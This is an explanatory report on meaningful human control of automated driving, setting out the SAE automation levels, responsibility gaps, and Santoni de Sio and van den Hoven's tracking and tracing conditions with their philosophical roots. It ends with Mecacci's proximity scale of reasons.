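# Meaningful human control of automated driving: the tracking and tracing conditions

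## What automated driving is and why control over it became a question

Automated driving is the use of hardware and software to perform part or all of the task of driving a road vehicle on a sustained basis. It includes both a car that keeps its lane on the motorway while the driver watches and a taxi with nobody in the driver's seat. Meaningful human control is a standard for judging such machines. It requires people to have enough control over an autonomous system to remain morally responsible for what it does, even when nobody is operating it directly. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), philosophers at Delft University of Technology, made the standard specific by setting two conditions, called tracking and tracing. They worked out these conditions for weapons and hoped to extend them to other machines, including self-driving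 cars.

### The levels of driving automation

Most people who write about automated driving use a six-level scale from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). SAE International is an association of engineers in the aerospace, car and commercial-vehicle industries. The scale is based on what a driver does. Operational control is direct, moment-to-moment steering, braking and accelerating. Tactical work includes planning an overtaking manoeuvre and signalling. Strategic work is deciding whether, when and where to travel, and the scale leaves it aside. The levels differ in how much operational control passes from the person to the machine, and in who has to watch the road.

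| Level | Name | Steering and speed | Watching the road | Taking over when the system cannot go on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Person | Person | Does not arise |
| 1 | Driver assistance | System does one, person the other | Person | Person, at once |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | System | Person, constantly | Person, at once |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | System | System | Person, on request |
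| 4 | High driving automation | System | System | System, within set limits |
| 5 | Full driving automation | System | System | System, wherever a person could drive |

A level applies to a feature while it is switched on, so one car may operate at several levels during a trip. The level describes the role that the design assigns to the person, whatever the person actually does. SAE International gives the example of somebody who uses adaptive cruise control and stops watching the road. That person is still the driver, but is neglecting the job. This matters for control because we can know who should be paying attention in a car at level 2 without knowing whether they are.

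Engineers design every feature below level 5 to work only under certain conditions, such as particular roads, weather and times of day. These conditions make up its operational design domain. One feature may work only on motorways in slow traffic and fair weather, another only inside a mapped city centre.

Mercedes-Benz has offered systems at both level 2 and level 3, and an article on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, *全球L3鼻祖亲手“判死刑”！奔驰弃用L3自动驾驶* (2026), describes how they differ. The level 2 system, MB.Drive Assist Pro, changes lanes, turns at junctions and responds to traffic lights throughout a trip, but the driver must hold the wheel, watch the road and bear the responsibility. With the level 3 system, Drive Pilot, the driver could let go of the wheel, look away and watch a film, and according to the article Mercedes took full responsibility for any accident. But Drive Pilot worked only at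 speeds up to 64 km/h, in congested motorway traffic, in daylight and clear weather, on roads with high-definition maps.

Mercedes left Drive Pilot out of the S-Class it launched in January 2026 because few customers had much use for it. Its level 2 successor is spreading, with an early-access programme in selected Californian cities from December 2026, according to Walford (2026) in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*. BMW does not offer level 3 on its facelifted 7 Series either, and cites weak demand, according to Padeanu (2026) in *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving*. BMW is still developing level 3, however, and Volkswagen has begun tests in the Chinese city of Hefei, aiming for deliveries in 2027, as Lambert (2026) reported in *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027*. For now, a private buyer of one of these German luxury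 cars is still legally the driver, even though the car does nearly all the driving.

The driverless taxis of the American company Waymo are the familiar example of level 4. The people inside have no part in operating the vehicle, but limits still apply to where it can drive, and these can change quickly. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reported that California's Department of Motor Vehicles had barred the cars from freeways, effective 11 November 2026. Three of them had driven into an active construction closure on Highway 101, without a collision or injury, and the department said that such incursions kept recurring despite corrective measures. Waymo then paused freeway driving across the United States, which it had allowed in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*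 (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). The episode shows a weakness in any operational design domain, which is that a type of road the company considers suitable for its cars can still contain hazards such as roadworks.

### Dual-mode vehicles and handovers

A dual-mode vehicle is a car that either a person or its automation can drive, with control switching between them. SAE International uses the term more narrowly, for vehicles that can also run without a driver. In *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems*, Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues (2022) thought a rapid move to level 5 unlikely. For the following 10 to 15 years, they expected two intermediate forms: dual-mode cars and small automated "pods" supervised by a person, possibly remotely. Four years later, their forecast looks about right for private cars, but robotaxis have advanced further than their description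 of pods suggests.

A handover is the transfer of the driving task between the automation and a person, in either direction. Suppose a level 3 system is driving in a motorway jam and reaches a crash that it cannot get past. It issues an alert, which SAE International calls a request to intervene, and the person in the driver's seat takes the wheel and steers round the wreckage. The system must be able to keep driving for at least several seconds after the alert. Before the alert, the person need not watch the road and need only be receptive, as somebody can react to a fire alarm without having monitored it. Whether people can put down a film and drive competently a few seconds later is an empirical question.

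In *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026) studied how car users, manufacturers and policymakers use the SAE scale. They found a mismatch between what it offers and what these groups understand and need, but concluded that a clearly better scheme would be hard to devise. The scale also has a deliberate limitation that matters more for this report. SAE International lists "control" as a deprecated term, and its levels specify who steers, who watches and who takes over, but not who controls the car in a sense that would justify blaming them for what it does.

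### Responsibility gaps

When an ordinary car hits a pedestrian, we can usually examine the driver's conduct, but automation makes this harder. The philosopher Andreas Matthias described the basic difficulty in 2004 for machine learning in general, and Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues summarise his argument. We can fairly blame people for a bad outcome only if they had some ability to predict and control it. Machines that learn may behave in ways that the people around them can hardly predict or control, and so may cause harm for which we can't fairly hold anyone responsible. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap.

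Some later writers put more weight on the opacity and complexity of present-day AI than on its capacity to learn. Others deny that AI creates responsibility gaps, or that such gaps are new. Santoni de Sio and his Delft colleague Giulio Mecacci took the problem seriously but argued in 2021 that "responsibility" covers four different things, any of which may be absent.

- Culpability is blameworthiness. There is a gap in it if a car kills somebody and no person had enough foresight or control to deserve the blame.
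- Moral accountability is the ability of people who belong to a system, such as drivers, to make sense of what it does and explain this to others. A driver who has no idea why the car braked hard on an empty road cannot give such an explanation.
- Public accountability is a similar capacity in public officials, who have to answer to some relevant forum. A road authority might be unable to explain to a parliament how the cars it admitted behave.
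- Active responsibility looks forward. It is the capacity to meet one's obligations concerning the system, and an engineer who does not realise that a certain hazard is theirs to prevent will not meet them.

The car examples are only illustrations, but they show why no single remedy is enough. Software that explains its own decisions might help the driver who has to account for the braking, but it would do little for an engineer who is unaware of an obligation. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci raise the same objection to proposals to grant AI systems legal personhood, which might fill a gap in liability but leave the other gaps open.

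The concern is partly about fairness to victims, who may have suffered a wrong that nobody answers for, and partly about safety. Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues argue that where responsibility is unclear, the people who could prevent a crash may be less able or less motivated to do so. This is plausible, but it is a claim about human behaviour and needs its own evidence.

### From weapons to cars

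The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over weapons that, once launched, select and attack targets without further human intervention. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven credit the principle to Article 36, a British campaign group. Under this principle, people, not computers and their algorithms, should remain in control of decisions to use lethal force, and so remain morally responsible for them. The diplomats and experts who discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations widely supported the idea.

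Meaningful human control was attractive partly because it required more than the older formula, "a human in the loop". Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven explain why that formula is too weak. A person may be present and able to affect part of a process, but not the parts that matter most morally. Or they may have so little information and so few options that they only press a button when a light comes on. Even someone whose actions make a real difference can lack the right kind of control if they are in no state to respond well or do not understand what the machine can do. Criminal responsibility also usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity, so it would be unfair to charge the nearest operator with a crime if they lacked these, and hard to convict them.

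Much of this also applies to the driver of a level 2 car. That driver is awake, behind the wheel and free to brake, and so is in the loop by any ordinary standard, but may not know which obstacles the system fails to recognise. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mention a 2016 death in which a car in automated mode misclassified a large white truck ahead as part of the sky.

Still, policymakers and engineers could agree that human control should be "meaningful" without knowing what laws or designs this required. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven derived two conditions from a philosophical theory of moral responsibility to make the principle more specific. The tracking condition requires the system's behaviour to vary with the relevant reasons of the relevant people, and with the facts that bear on those reasons. The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in the system's design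 or use to understand both what the system can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for it.

Neither the tracking nor the tracing condition requires a person to steer, so a driverless taxi could in principle satisfy both. A car with an attentive driver could still fail one. This is the account's most distinctive feature, and it departs greatly from the older idea, found in the international road traffic conventions of 1949 and 1968, that control means one operator's ability to steer the vehicle directly.

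### The Delft project and its wide sense of "system"

From 2017 to 2021, a project at Delft brought together philosophers, psychologists and traffic engineers to apply the tracking and tracing conditions to cars. The philosophers studied what meaningful human control is and how it bears on moral and legal responsibility. The psychologists studied how automation affects people's abilities and motivation, and what a person needs in order to keep an automated car under control. The engineers studied how to secure that control in real traffic, where human and automated drivers mix, without making the road system less efficient.

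Researchers at Delft have since continued this work. In *Automated Vehicles*, a white paper for manufacturers, road authorities and regulators, Calvert, Johnsen and George complain that current practice deals with the problem one-sidedly by always making the driver responsible. "Always" is too strong, since Mercedes reportedly accepted responsibility for Drive Pilot and a Waymo taxi has no driver. But the complaint fits level 2 well enough, and they reasonably doubt that we can expect somebody who has become nearly a passenger to take the wheel at any moment.

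In all this work, "system" means more than the car. Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues include drivers, policymakers, traffic regulations and the technology itself, and Calvert and colleagues arrange much the same elements in three layers of humans, vehicles and infrastructure. For example, if a car's sensors do poorly in low light, its makers can restrict its operational design domain to daylight, and legislators can forbid its use outside that domain. Both steps serve the human reason of not hurting people, without changing how well the sensors work. Similarly, if an automated car is stuck behind double-parked vehicles because it will not cross a solid centre line on its own, staff at a traffic management centre could give it permission to cross, with due regard for safety.

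The wide sense changes what counts as a failure of control. Considered alone, the Waymo cars in the Highway 101 closure did not respond to an obvious human reason, the safety of people working on the road. If the system includes the regulator, it did respond, after repeated incursions, by taking the cars off the freeway. Both descriptions are accurate, but the second is rather lenient, since almost any system will look responsive if given long enough to react. A useful test of control must therefore specify who has to respond and how soon. The evidence on whether automated driving can meet the two conditions comes from philosophical argument, crash investigations, expert scoring, simulator experiments, interviews, computer models and law.

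## The philosophical argument for the tracking and tracing conditions

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven derived tracking and tracing from a theory of when one person is responsible for their own action, rather than from a study of machines. They extended the theory to cover machines and the many people around them, then restated its two requirements to apply to the people and machines together. The original theory is well developed, though disputed. The extension is the weaker step, and much of what remains unclear about the two conditions comes from it.

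### Guidance control

The theory is a form of compatibilism, the view that people can be responsible for what they do even if earlier causes fully explain it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven chose this starting point for a practical reason. Some philosophers hold that responsibility depends on a special human power to escape ordinary causes, and on that view handing a decision to a machine threatens to remove responsibility for it. Sceptics about free will think that nobody is ever responsible, so a theory of control would have no responsibility to preserve. Hobbes, Hume and other early compatibilists required only that an action come from the person's own desires and not from coercion, but many actions of people with serious mental disorders meet that condition. Present-day compatibilists instead require a capacity for rational control.

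The version that the two Delft philosophers chose comes from a 1998 book by the American philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who call this capacity guidance control. Fischer (2010), in *Precis of My Way*, explains it with a driving example. A driver wants to turn right, turns the wheel and guides the car round the corner. Unknown to the driver, the steering is broken, and the car would have gone right even if the driver had tried to go left. The driver could not have made the car go anywhere else but still guided it, unlike someone who jerks the wheel during a seizure. Fischer calls the missing power to send the car elsewhere regulative control, and argues that responsibility does not require it.

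A person in a level 2 car can override the software, which is a form of regulative control, but may still lack guidance control over what the car does while the software steers. This distinction gives a reason to doubt the common assumption that drivers of automated cars are in control because they can override.

Guidance control requires that the mechanism producing an action be moderately reason-responsive and that it be the agent's own. To test for responsiveness, we hold the mechanism fixed and ask whether the agent would choose and act differently in a range of other situations where there were good reasons to do so. These situations are evidence about the mechanism that actually operated, and the agent need not have been able to bring them about.

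The word "moderately" excludes two extremes, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *State of the Art* illustrates with Matilda, a woman enjoying a waltz. She would not stop for $100 but would stop for $1,000. If she would stop for exactly $1,000 but not for $1,001, her responses would form no sane pattern, and we would doubt that she was responsible. If she would stop for $1,000 or any larger amount, her responses form a coherent pattern. She can then be responsible even if she would keep dancing after hearing that her mother was badly hurt. If responsibility required responding to every good reason, nobody who knowingly does wrong would be responsible.

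Fischer and Ravizza also separate recognising a reason from acting on it. Suppose an agoraphobic man sees somebody in the street whom he could rescue at no serious risk. He knows he ought to go out, but his phobia makes it extremely hard. He recognises the reason but cannot react to it, so he has an excuse. Potent drugs, brain lesions, addiction and coercive threats can excuse people in similar ways.

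The ownership condition addresses cases in which someone under hypnosis or secret brain stimulation might respond to reasons perfectly well, but the responses would not be their own. On Fischer and Ravizza's view, people make a mechanism their own by taking responsibility for it. They must recognize, on appropriate evidence, that their choices have effects in the world and that others may fairly praise, resent or blame them for those effects. A person who settles an important matter by tossing a coin knows that the method is random and cannot blame the coin for the result. This example is relevant to automated driving because it is a simple case of acting through a device.

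Critics have found two relevant difficulties, both described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Both get worse when the mechanism that produces an action includes a machine. First, Fischer and Ravizza have no principled way to decide when two actions come from the same mechanism, and rely on intuitions about examples. Second, if ownership depends on how people see themselves, someone could escape responsibility by never accepting it, although we often blame people for exactly that refusal. Fischer has replied that he could, if necessary, give up the subjective element without losing his main claims.

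### From one mind to a system of people and machines

Fischer and Ravizza wrote mainly about mechanisms inside one person. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended this account using the idea of the extended mind, which Andy Clark and David Chalmers put forward in 1998. On this view, human thinking extends beyond the brain into the body and the things around it. If so, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reasoned, control over action can also extend to artefacts and engineering systems. And if we treat an autonomous system as part of the mechanism through which people act, the requirements for guidance control can apply to the whole mechanism.

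The appeal to the extended mind is unnecessary and would also be insufficient. It is unnecessary because Fischer uses "mechanism" to mean roughly "way", and expressly denies that he means some special object. A driver who switches on lane-keeping gets home in a way that involves software, whether or not the software is part of the driver's mind. One can therefore reject Clark and Chalmers's view entirely and still ask whether that way of getting home responds to reasons.

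The extended mind thesis would not be enough to support the argument, because an extended mind is still one person's mind. The thesis might make the car part of the driver's thinking, or perhaps the engineer's. But a driving system in the Delft sense includes drivers, engineers, traffic authorities and legislators, who may want and know different things. The argument therefore needs a further premise, that requirements which ground responsibility when one person meets them also ground it when several people and a machine meet them jointly. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven put the step as a conditional ("if we consider...") and offer little argument for this premise, apart from cases in which responsibility plausibly passes from one person to another. It seems best to regard guidance control as the model for their conditions rather than as a proof of them, and to judge the conditions by whether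 they lead to sensible conclusions about actual cases.

The widening also allows one part of a system to recognise a reason and another to act on it. One person does both in an ordinary action, but with an automated car, people may recognise the reason, perhaps years earlier, and the machine acts on it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that the machine therefore needs no general ability to understand morality. A car can satisfy their conditions without understanding why it is bad to injure a cyclist. Engineers can build a system that meets these conditions far more easily than one that must understand morality.

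It also makes the question of sameness practical. We have fairly firm intuitions about whether a person acted from ordinary reasoning or from a seizure, but none about whether a car is the same mechanism after an overnight software update or with a different driver. Evidence that the old version responded to reasons applies to the new one only if the two are the same in the relevant respects, so somebody has to decide which respects are relevant.

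### Tracking: Nozick's conditionals

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven borrowed from the theory of knowledge to explain what responsiveness means for a machine. Philosophers had long defined knowledge as justified true belief, until Edmund Gettier published counterexamples in 1963. The Delft paper gives a counterexample of this kind about tennis. A viewer sees Federer about to beat Nadal in the Wimbledon final, goes to make coffee, comes back to see Federer serving at match point, and turns off the television. But rain has stopped play, and the BBC is showing last year's final between the same two players, which Federer won. Play later resumes, and Federer wins this year's final too. The viewer has a justified true belief that Federer is champion, but does not know it.

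The American philosopher Robert Nozick proposed a remedy in 1981. In a later reprint, Nozick (1988), in *Knowledge and Scepticism*, sets out four conditions for a person S to know a proposition p:

1. p is true.
2. S believes that p.
3. If p were not true, S would not believe that p.
4. If p were true, S would believe that p.

The tennis viewer fails condition 3, because they would have believed that Federer won even if he had lost. When all four conditions hold, S's belief "tracks" the truth.

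Conditions 3 and 4 are subjunctive conditionals, which concern what would happen and not only what does. Roughly, we take the situations most like the actual one in which the "if" clause holds, and check whether the rest holds in all of them. Nozick discusses Henry, who drives through the countryside and correctly identifies a barn. If the district is full of expert papier-mâché copies, Henry does not know that he is looking at a barn, because a copy would have fooled him. If the copies are all in some other country, he may well know. His eyesight and belief are the same in both cases, and only the surroundings differ.

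The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The distinction applied to knowledge* gives a fuller version in which S reaches the belief by some method M, and the conditionals concern what S would believe by using M. This version suits machines because a detection system can be the method.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate a failure of tracking with software that learned to distinguish photographs of wolves and huskies. In their telling, it sorted new pictures without error, but only because it was tracking the background, which had snow in the wolf pictures and not in the husky pictures. It would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

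In the original experiment, described in *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had all taken a machine-learning course. These included a husky in snow misclassified as a wolf and a wolf without snow misclassified as a husky. Ten of the students still trusted the classifier to work well in the real world. After the students saw explanations of the individual predictions, only three did, and the number who mentioned snow or the background as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25.

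This correction doesn't affect the philosophical point, which depends on which feature the classifier used, not on its score. But the experiment is at least as relevant to tracing. More than a third of the technically trained students trusted the classifier even though they could see its mistakes, which suggests that months of driving a car may not teach drivers what it can do. However, the sample was small, and the students saw the same pictures twice, so the second look may account for part of the improvement.

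### Detecting a cyclist

To apply the conditionals to a car, let p be "there is a cyclist in the car's path", and let M be the car's detection system.

| Situation | What the detection system must do | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| A cyclist is in the path | Register a cyclist | The car drives on |
| No cyclist is in the path | Register none | The car brakes for nothing, and somebody may hit it from behind |
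| A cyclist is in the path, but the surroundings differ (dusk, rain, a loaded bicycle, no cycle lane) | Still register a cyclist | The car copes only with scenes like those used in its development |

Suppose that most of the cyclists in the training pictures were riding in painted cycle lanes, and the software came to rely on the paint. The car would brake correctly for cyclists in a painted lane, but it would also brake when the lane was empty and fail to brake for a cyclist on an unmarked country road. Test drives along busy cycle lanes would reveal neither fault, however many kilometres they covered. Engineers can find these faults only by varying the cyclist and the surroundings separately.

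On Nozick's approach, tracking has to hold only across situations close to the actual one. For a car, the operational design domain could define which situations are close. A taxi confined to a desert city, for example, would not need to recognise cyclists in a blizzard. But the domain is only a rough guide to what is close, as the case of the Waymo cars in the Highway 101 closure showed.

Read strictly, the tracking condition also demands perfection. A single miss in a nearby situation would make the conditional false, so no detector would satisfy it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that probabilistic systems can still track, and that in practice we may need to set a reasonable threshold of reliability for each purpose. This is sensible, but it makes tracking close to a requirement for a minimum level of reliability.

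Reliability requirements face the generality problem. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, any process that forms a belief belongs to many types at once, and these types are not equally reliable. One failure to brake can be counted as a test of detecting road users, of detecting cyclists at night, or of detecting this cyclist on this corner at 10.14 pm. Under the broadest description, success in easy conditions can hide a serious weakness. The narrowest description covers only one case, so the system's measured reliability is either 0% or 100%. No solution is widely accepted. The generality problem affects any statistical test of safety, not just the Delft account, but it means that whoever chooses the test categories may determine whether a car counts as under control.

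### Tracking reasons as well as facts

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that tracking requires a system to respond both to the facts and to the moral reasons of the relevant people. A car that registered every cyclist correctly but passed them at a distance of ten centimetres would endanger them by failing to respond to those reasons. Cyclists would also be in danger from a car whose software gave them generous room but failed to register them in the rain, because it would not be responding to the facts.

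The relation to reasons is counterfactual too, in that the system would behave differently if the relevant people had different reasons. Suppose a city gives cyclists priority on a street. The street and its cyclists look the same as before, but the city now has a different reason concerning them, and a system that tracks that reason will make its cars give way. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) keeps this reading and defines tracking as systematic covariation between a system's behaviour and people's relevant reasons. This definition excludes behaviour that matches people's reasons only by luck. For example, a car that slows down outside a school only because the road is rough there does not, taken alone, track anybody's concern for the children.

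The tracking condition requires a decision-making system to "demonstrably and verifiably be responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances", however many layers of software, models and devices lie between a person and the final effect. On this wording, a car that responds to the right reasons is still not under meaningful human control if its maker cannot show that it does. This fits the purpose of the condition, since people can hardly rely on responsiveness for which nobody has evidence.

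The tracking condition requires the reasons to be human but doesn't specify whose they must be. They might belong to the driver, a designer or a legislator, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think this has to be decided case by case. Delft researchers later tried to order these reasons by how close they are to a single movement of the car.

In a footnote, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine a cockpit gauge that always shows 10% more fuel than there is. The gauge tracks the fuel level for a crew who know about the bias, but not for a new crew who haven't been told. Similarly, a car that always begins to brake late for cyclists may serve an owner who has learned to allow for it, but endanger someone who rents it for a weekend. Tracking therefore depends partly on what users know, so we cannot certify it by testing the machine alone.

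### Tracing: the drunk driver and the pilot

The tracing condition develops Fischer and Ravizza's requirement of ownership, using the familiar idea that responsibility for an outcome can trace back to an earlier choice. A drunk driver who causes a serious crash may be too incapacitated at that moment to meet the ordinary conditions for responsibility. We still hold the driver responsible because they chose to drink, knowing that they would drive home afterwards and that the drive might end badly. If somebody had secretly drugged the driver's tea, responsibility would trace back to that person instead.

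The drunk-driving example involves only one person, so Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use an example from aviation to extend the argument to several people and an intelligent machine. Modern aircraft have collision avoidance systems that steer them apart. In a split-second emergency, the pilot should normally defer to the system but may override it in certain cases, for example if the other pilot is obviously overriding theirs. The pilot may have no chance during the emergency to work out whether the system can be trusted. They therefore have a duty to check beforehand, or have someone check for them, that the cockpit will allow them to do what they ought to do. A pilot who could have checked but did not, and is then locked into a system that prevents them from avoiding a collision, may be responsible for it.

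However, pilots cannot check everything themselves, so they rely on engineers, inspectors, mechanics and administrators. If one of these people fails in their duty, responsibility may trace back to that person and leave the pilot blameless. Designers therefore must not make the pilot's check impossible or unduly difficult, and arguably ought to make it easier.

The same reasoning applies well to a level 2 car. A driver who reacts too late to a failure on the motorway may have had no real chance to respond in the final second. The relevant question is whether they had a fair chance to learn about that kind of failure before they switched the system on, and whether the carmaker gave them that chance.

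On this basis Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven state the tracing condition. The system's actions must be traceable to a proper moral understanding on the part of at least one person in its design history or its use, somebody who helps to design, program, operate or deploy it. That person must meet two sub-conditions:

- They understand, or are in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have in the world.
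- They understand, or are in a position to understand, that other people may justifiably blame or otherwise judge them for the system's effects, given their own part in it.

These closely follow the first two beliefs that Fischer and Ravizza require for taking responsibility. Their third requirement, that the beliefs rest on appropriate evidence, is not stated separately, though it is presumably part of "understanding".

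Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, asks whether the person needs expert knowledge of a system's inner logic or only needs to know how it typically behaves. He says that the account is deliberately vague on this point so that people can adapt it to different designs. For a driver, knowledge of typical behaviour seems the wrong target, because a driver needs to know the situations in which the car will fail, and these are mostly untypical.

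### Why one person must meet both sub-conditions

A system can have people with knowledge and people with responsibility, and still not benefit from either if they are different people. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven make this point about programmers and military commanders, but it easily extends to cars.

Suppose a carmaker's engineers know their level 2 system often fails to detect cyclists at dusk. They don't consider themselves responsible for the resulting crashes, because the manual says the driver is responsible. The driver fully accepts this responsibility, but after months of uneventful evening trips, believes the car detects everything. One evening, the car hits a cyclist.

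The engineers could have foreseen the crash but thought preventing it was someone else's job, while the driver accepted that job but didn't know there was anything to prevent. Taken together, the group's knowledge and acceptance of responsibility look like control, but nobody was in a position to combine them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that such a case contains a responsibility gap.

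Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's verdict is attractive, but it does not quite follow from the wording of the condition. The engineers know the system's limits, and they are surely "in a position to understand" that people may blame them, since a few minutes' honest thought would show it. They therefore seem to meet both sub-conditions, which would leave no gap. In discussing the split case, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven in effect tighten the second sub-condition to require actual awareness.

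The looser reading stops people from escaping blame by refusing to think about their role, which the old objection to Fischer and Ravizza's view of ownership said that view allowed. The stricter reading is better for preventing harm, because engineers who could realise that a hazard is their responsibility, but don't, will leave it unfixed. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say explicitly that tracing is meant not only to find somebody to blame after an accident, but also to ensure that there are always people along the chain who are able and motivated to prevent bad outcomes. The stricter reading is the right one for that purpose, and a carmaker cannot satisfy it by writing a sentence in a manual.

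The phrase "at least one person" raises a similar worry. Outside the debate on cars, *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) takes the 2018 account to be met as long as some of the many people involved satisfy the conditions, and proposes a continuum of control for scientists instead. If one person is enough, a single conscientious engineer who understands the dusk problem and feels responsible for it would meet the tracing condition for an entire fleet, even without the authority to delay a release. Neither sub-condition mentions the power to act. Kozlovski partly fills this gap. In his reading, a safety driver or software engineer named as the responsible person also needs suitable training, and the design must make it technologically feasible for them to act on their responsibility. This requirement is stronger than the 2018 definition but closer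 to its purpose.

### Control without good behaviour

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe tracking and tracing as necessary conditions of meaningful human control, which they consider necessary, but not sufficient, for a system to be morally good. In their example, a commander knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of armed conflict, but uses it in an unlawful attack anyway to gain a military advantage. They hold that the attack is wrong but still under meaningful human control, because the weapon responds to the commander's reasons, even though these are bad, and the commander understands both the weapon and their own culpability.

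A driver who deliberately ran somebody down with an automated car, having found out which pedestrians it fails to register, would be in much the same position. We could easily say who was responsible. The account is designed to secure this clarity about responsibility, so judging a car to be "under meaningful human control" does not certify that it is safe. Conversely, a car might have an excellent crash record and still fail the conditions, because its good results depend on a cue like the snow, or because nobody both understands it and accepts responsibility for it.

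### The first application to driving

The 2018 paper ends with a short discussion of automated cars, presented as guidelines for designers. Under the tracking guideline, designers must first settle which people and reasons are relevant, and how responsive the system must be to them. For cars, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven answer that the system must always obey all the traffic rules set by the public authority. It must sometimes also follow unwritten conventions that serve road users' interests, but it may ignore an individual driver's idiosyncratic interpretation of these norms. They acknowledge that people may disagree about this answer.

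The words "always" and "all" in the guideline look too strong. A car that never crosses a solid line will stay stuck behind double-parked vehicles, and a sensible legislator would not want that, even though they would not want cars to break the law freely. The guideline is also hard to reconcile with the example of the commander, because if an unlawful attack can be under meaningful human control, it is not obvious why an unlawful overtaking manoeuvre can't be. One possible reply is that relevant reasons differ between contexts, but philosophers have since disputed whether the reasons must be good ones.

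Their next proposal is to change the road. If a car cannot deal safely with pedestrians and cyclists, a road authority may still be able to keep it under meaningful human control by giving it a separate lane where it will not meet them. In terms of the conditionals, a barrier makes a cyclist appearing in front of the car a more remote possibility, so the car's inability to handle that situation matters less. This is probably the most useful practical idea in the paper, since it allows a car with limited abilities to be under meaningful human control in a suitable place. But the solution is only as reliable as the barrier, and it may take road space from cyclists, who have their own reasons.

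Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that tracing requires designing social institutions as well as cars and roads. Engineers should ask which tasks are best given to the computer and which to the driver, but researchers must also find out when drivers are able and motivated to do their part. For assisted cruise control, for instance, researchers need psychological data on whether drivers can reasonably be expected to supervise the system as the rules require. Where drivers fall short, they may need new training and new licences. New liability rules alone are not enough, because a law can make drivers answerable for a car without helping them understand it better.

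## Ranking the reasons a car should respond to

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven left designers to settle case by case whose reasons a car should track. Designers need more guidance, because a driver, a pedestrian and a legislator may want different things from the same car at the same time. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio tried to provide it for dual-mode vehicles in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* (2019). They ordered reasons by how close each is to the car's movements, and gave an example of a procedure for choosing between them. They also treated tracking and tracing as matters of degree, so a designer can ask which of two cars is under more meaningful human control.

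### Michon's three levels

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio started from John Michon's 1985 model, which traffic psychologists and engineers already used. It divides the driver's task into strategic planning, tactical manoeuvring and operational control, with the higher levels coordinating and constraining the lower ones. SAE International distinguishes the same three kinds of work.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio turn this model into a general notion of control, which they think is too easy to satisfy. A system is under someone's control to the extent that it responds to their plans, manoeuvres or operations, and they lose control only when it responds to none of these. Somebody asleep in a driverless taxi would count as controlling it because they chose the destination, even if they had no idea how the car worked. The software would count as a controller too, since it directs the car's movements.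 But we can hold only people responsible for a crash, so we can't determine who should answer for one by using a notion of control that treats people and software alike.

These criticisms are fair, but they apply to a definition that Mecacci and Santoni de Sio devised themselves. Michon described a driver's tasks, and Mecacci and Santoni de Sio admit that it is unclear how his levels relate to control in general. We could make the definition stricter by requiring the car to respond to a person's plans, manoeuvres and operations at once, but by that definition nobody could control a driverless car. The better reason to go beyond Michon is that his levels describe one driver and leave out the reasons of legislators, road designers and pedestrians.

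### Intentions, plans and norms

To make room for these other people, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio turned to the philosophy of action, which studies how reasons explain what people do. In her 1957 book *Intention*, Elizabeth Anscombe distinguished opening a door intentionally, entering a flat with the intention of stealing, and intending to go to the cinema tonight. These intentions differ in how close they are to the action. Anscombe also held that the main role of intentions is to make sense of behaviour, and that physical explanations are better for identifying its causes.

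Michael Bratman added an account of plans in the 1980s. An intention about the distant future usually belongs to a larger plan, which coordinates a person's activities over time and with other people's. People are somewhat reluctant to reconsider their plans, and they tend to keep their other intentions consistent with them. Joseph Raz argued that rules and norms can also be reasons for action. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio think these structure behaviour much as plans do, so they extend the range of reasons from a driver's intention to brake to a legislator's decision about speed limits.

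A car's movement can have several reasons at once. A car steers right because the driver intends to leave the motorway. She is leaving it to get home early, and she wants to be home early so that she is rested for work. All of these reasons explain the movement. Donald Davidson called this the accordion effect, because we can stretch or compress the description. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio apply the same idea to systems of people and machines, so a legislator's reasons can help explain why a car brakes, although the legislator did nothing at that moment. Such explanations are easy to supply afterwards, but tracking also requires that the car would have behaved differently if the legislator had had different reasons.

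### The proximity scale

The resulting proximity scale orders reasons by how closely they influence the system's behaviour. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio describe it as continuous, and group reasons into classes only for convenience. The examples below are ordered from the most proximal to the most distal.

| Kind of reason | Example | Typical holder |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate intention | To brake or steer right | Driver |
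| Intention about a manoeuvre | To leave at the next exit | Driver |
| Plan | To get home safely | Driver or passenger |
| Norm | To stop and help after an accident | Government |
| Value | To protect human life | Society |

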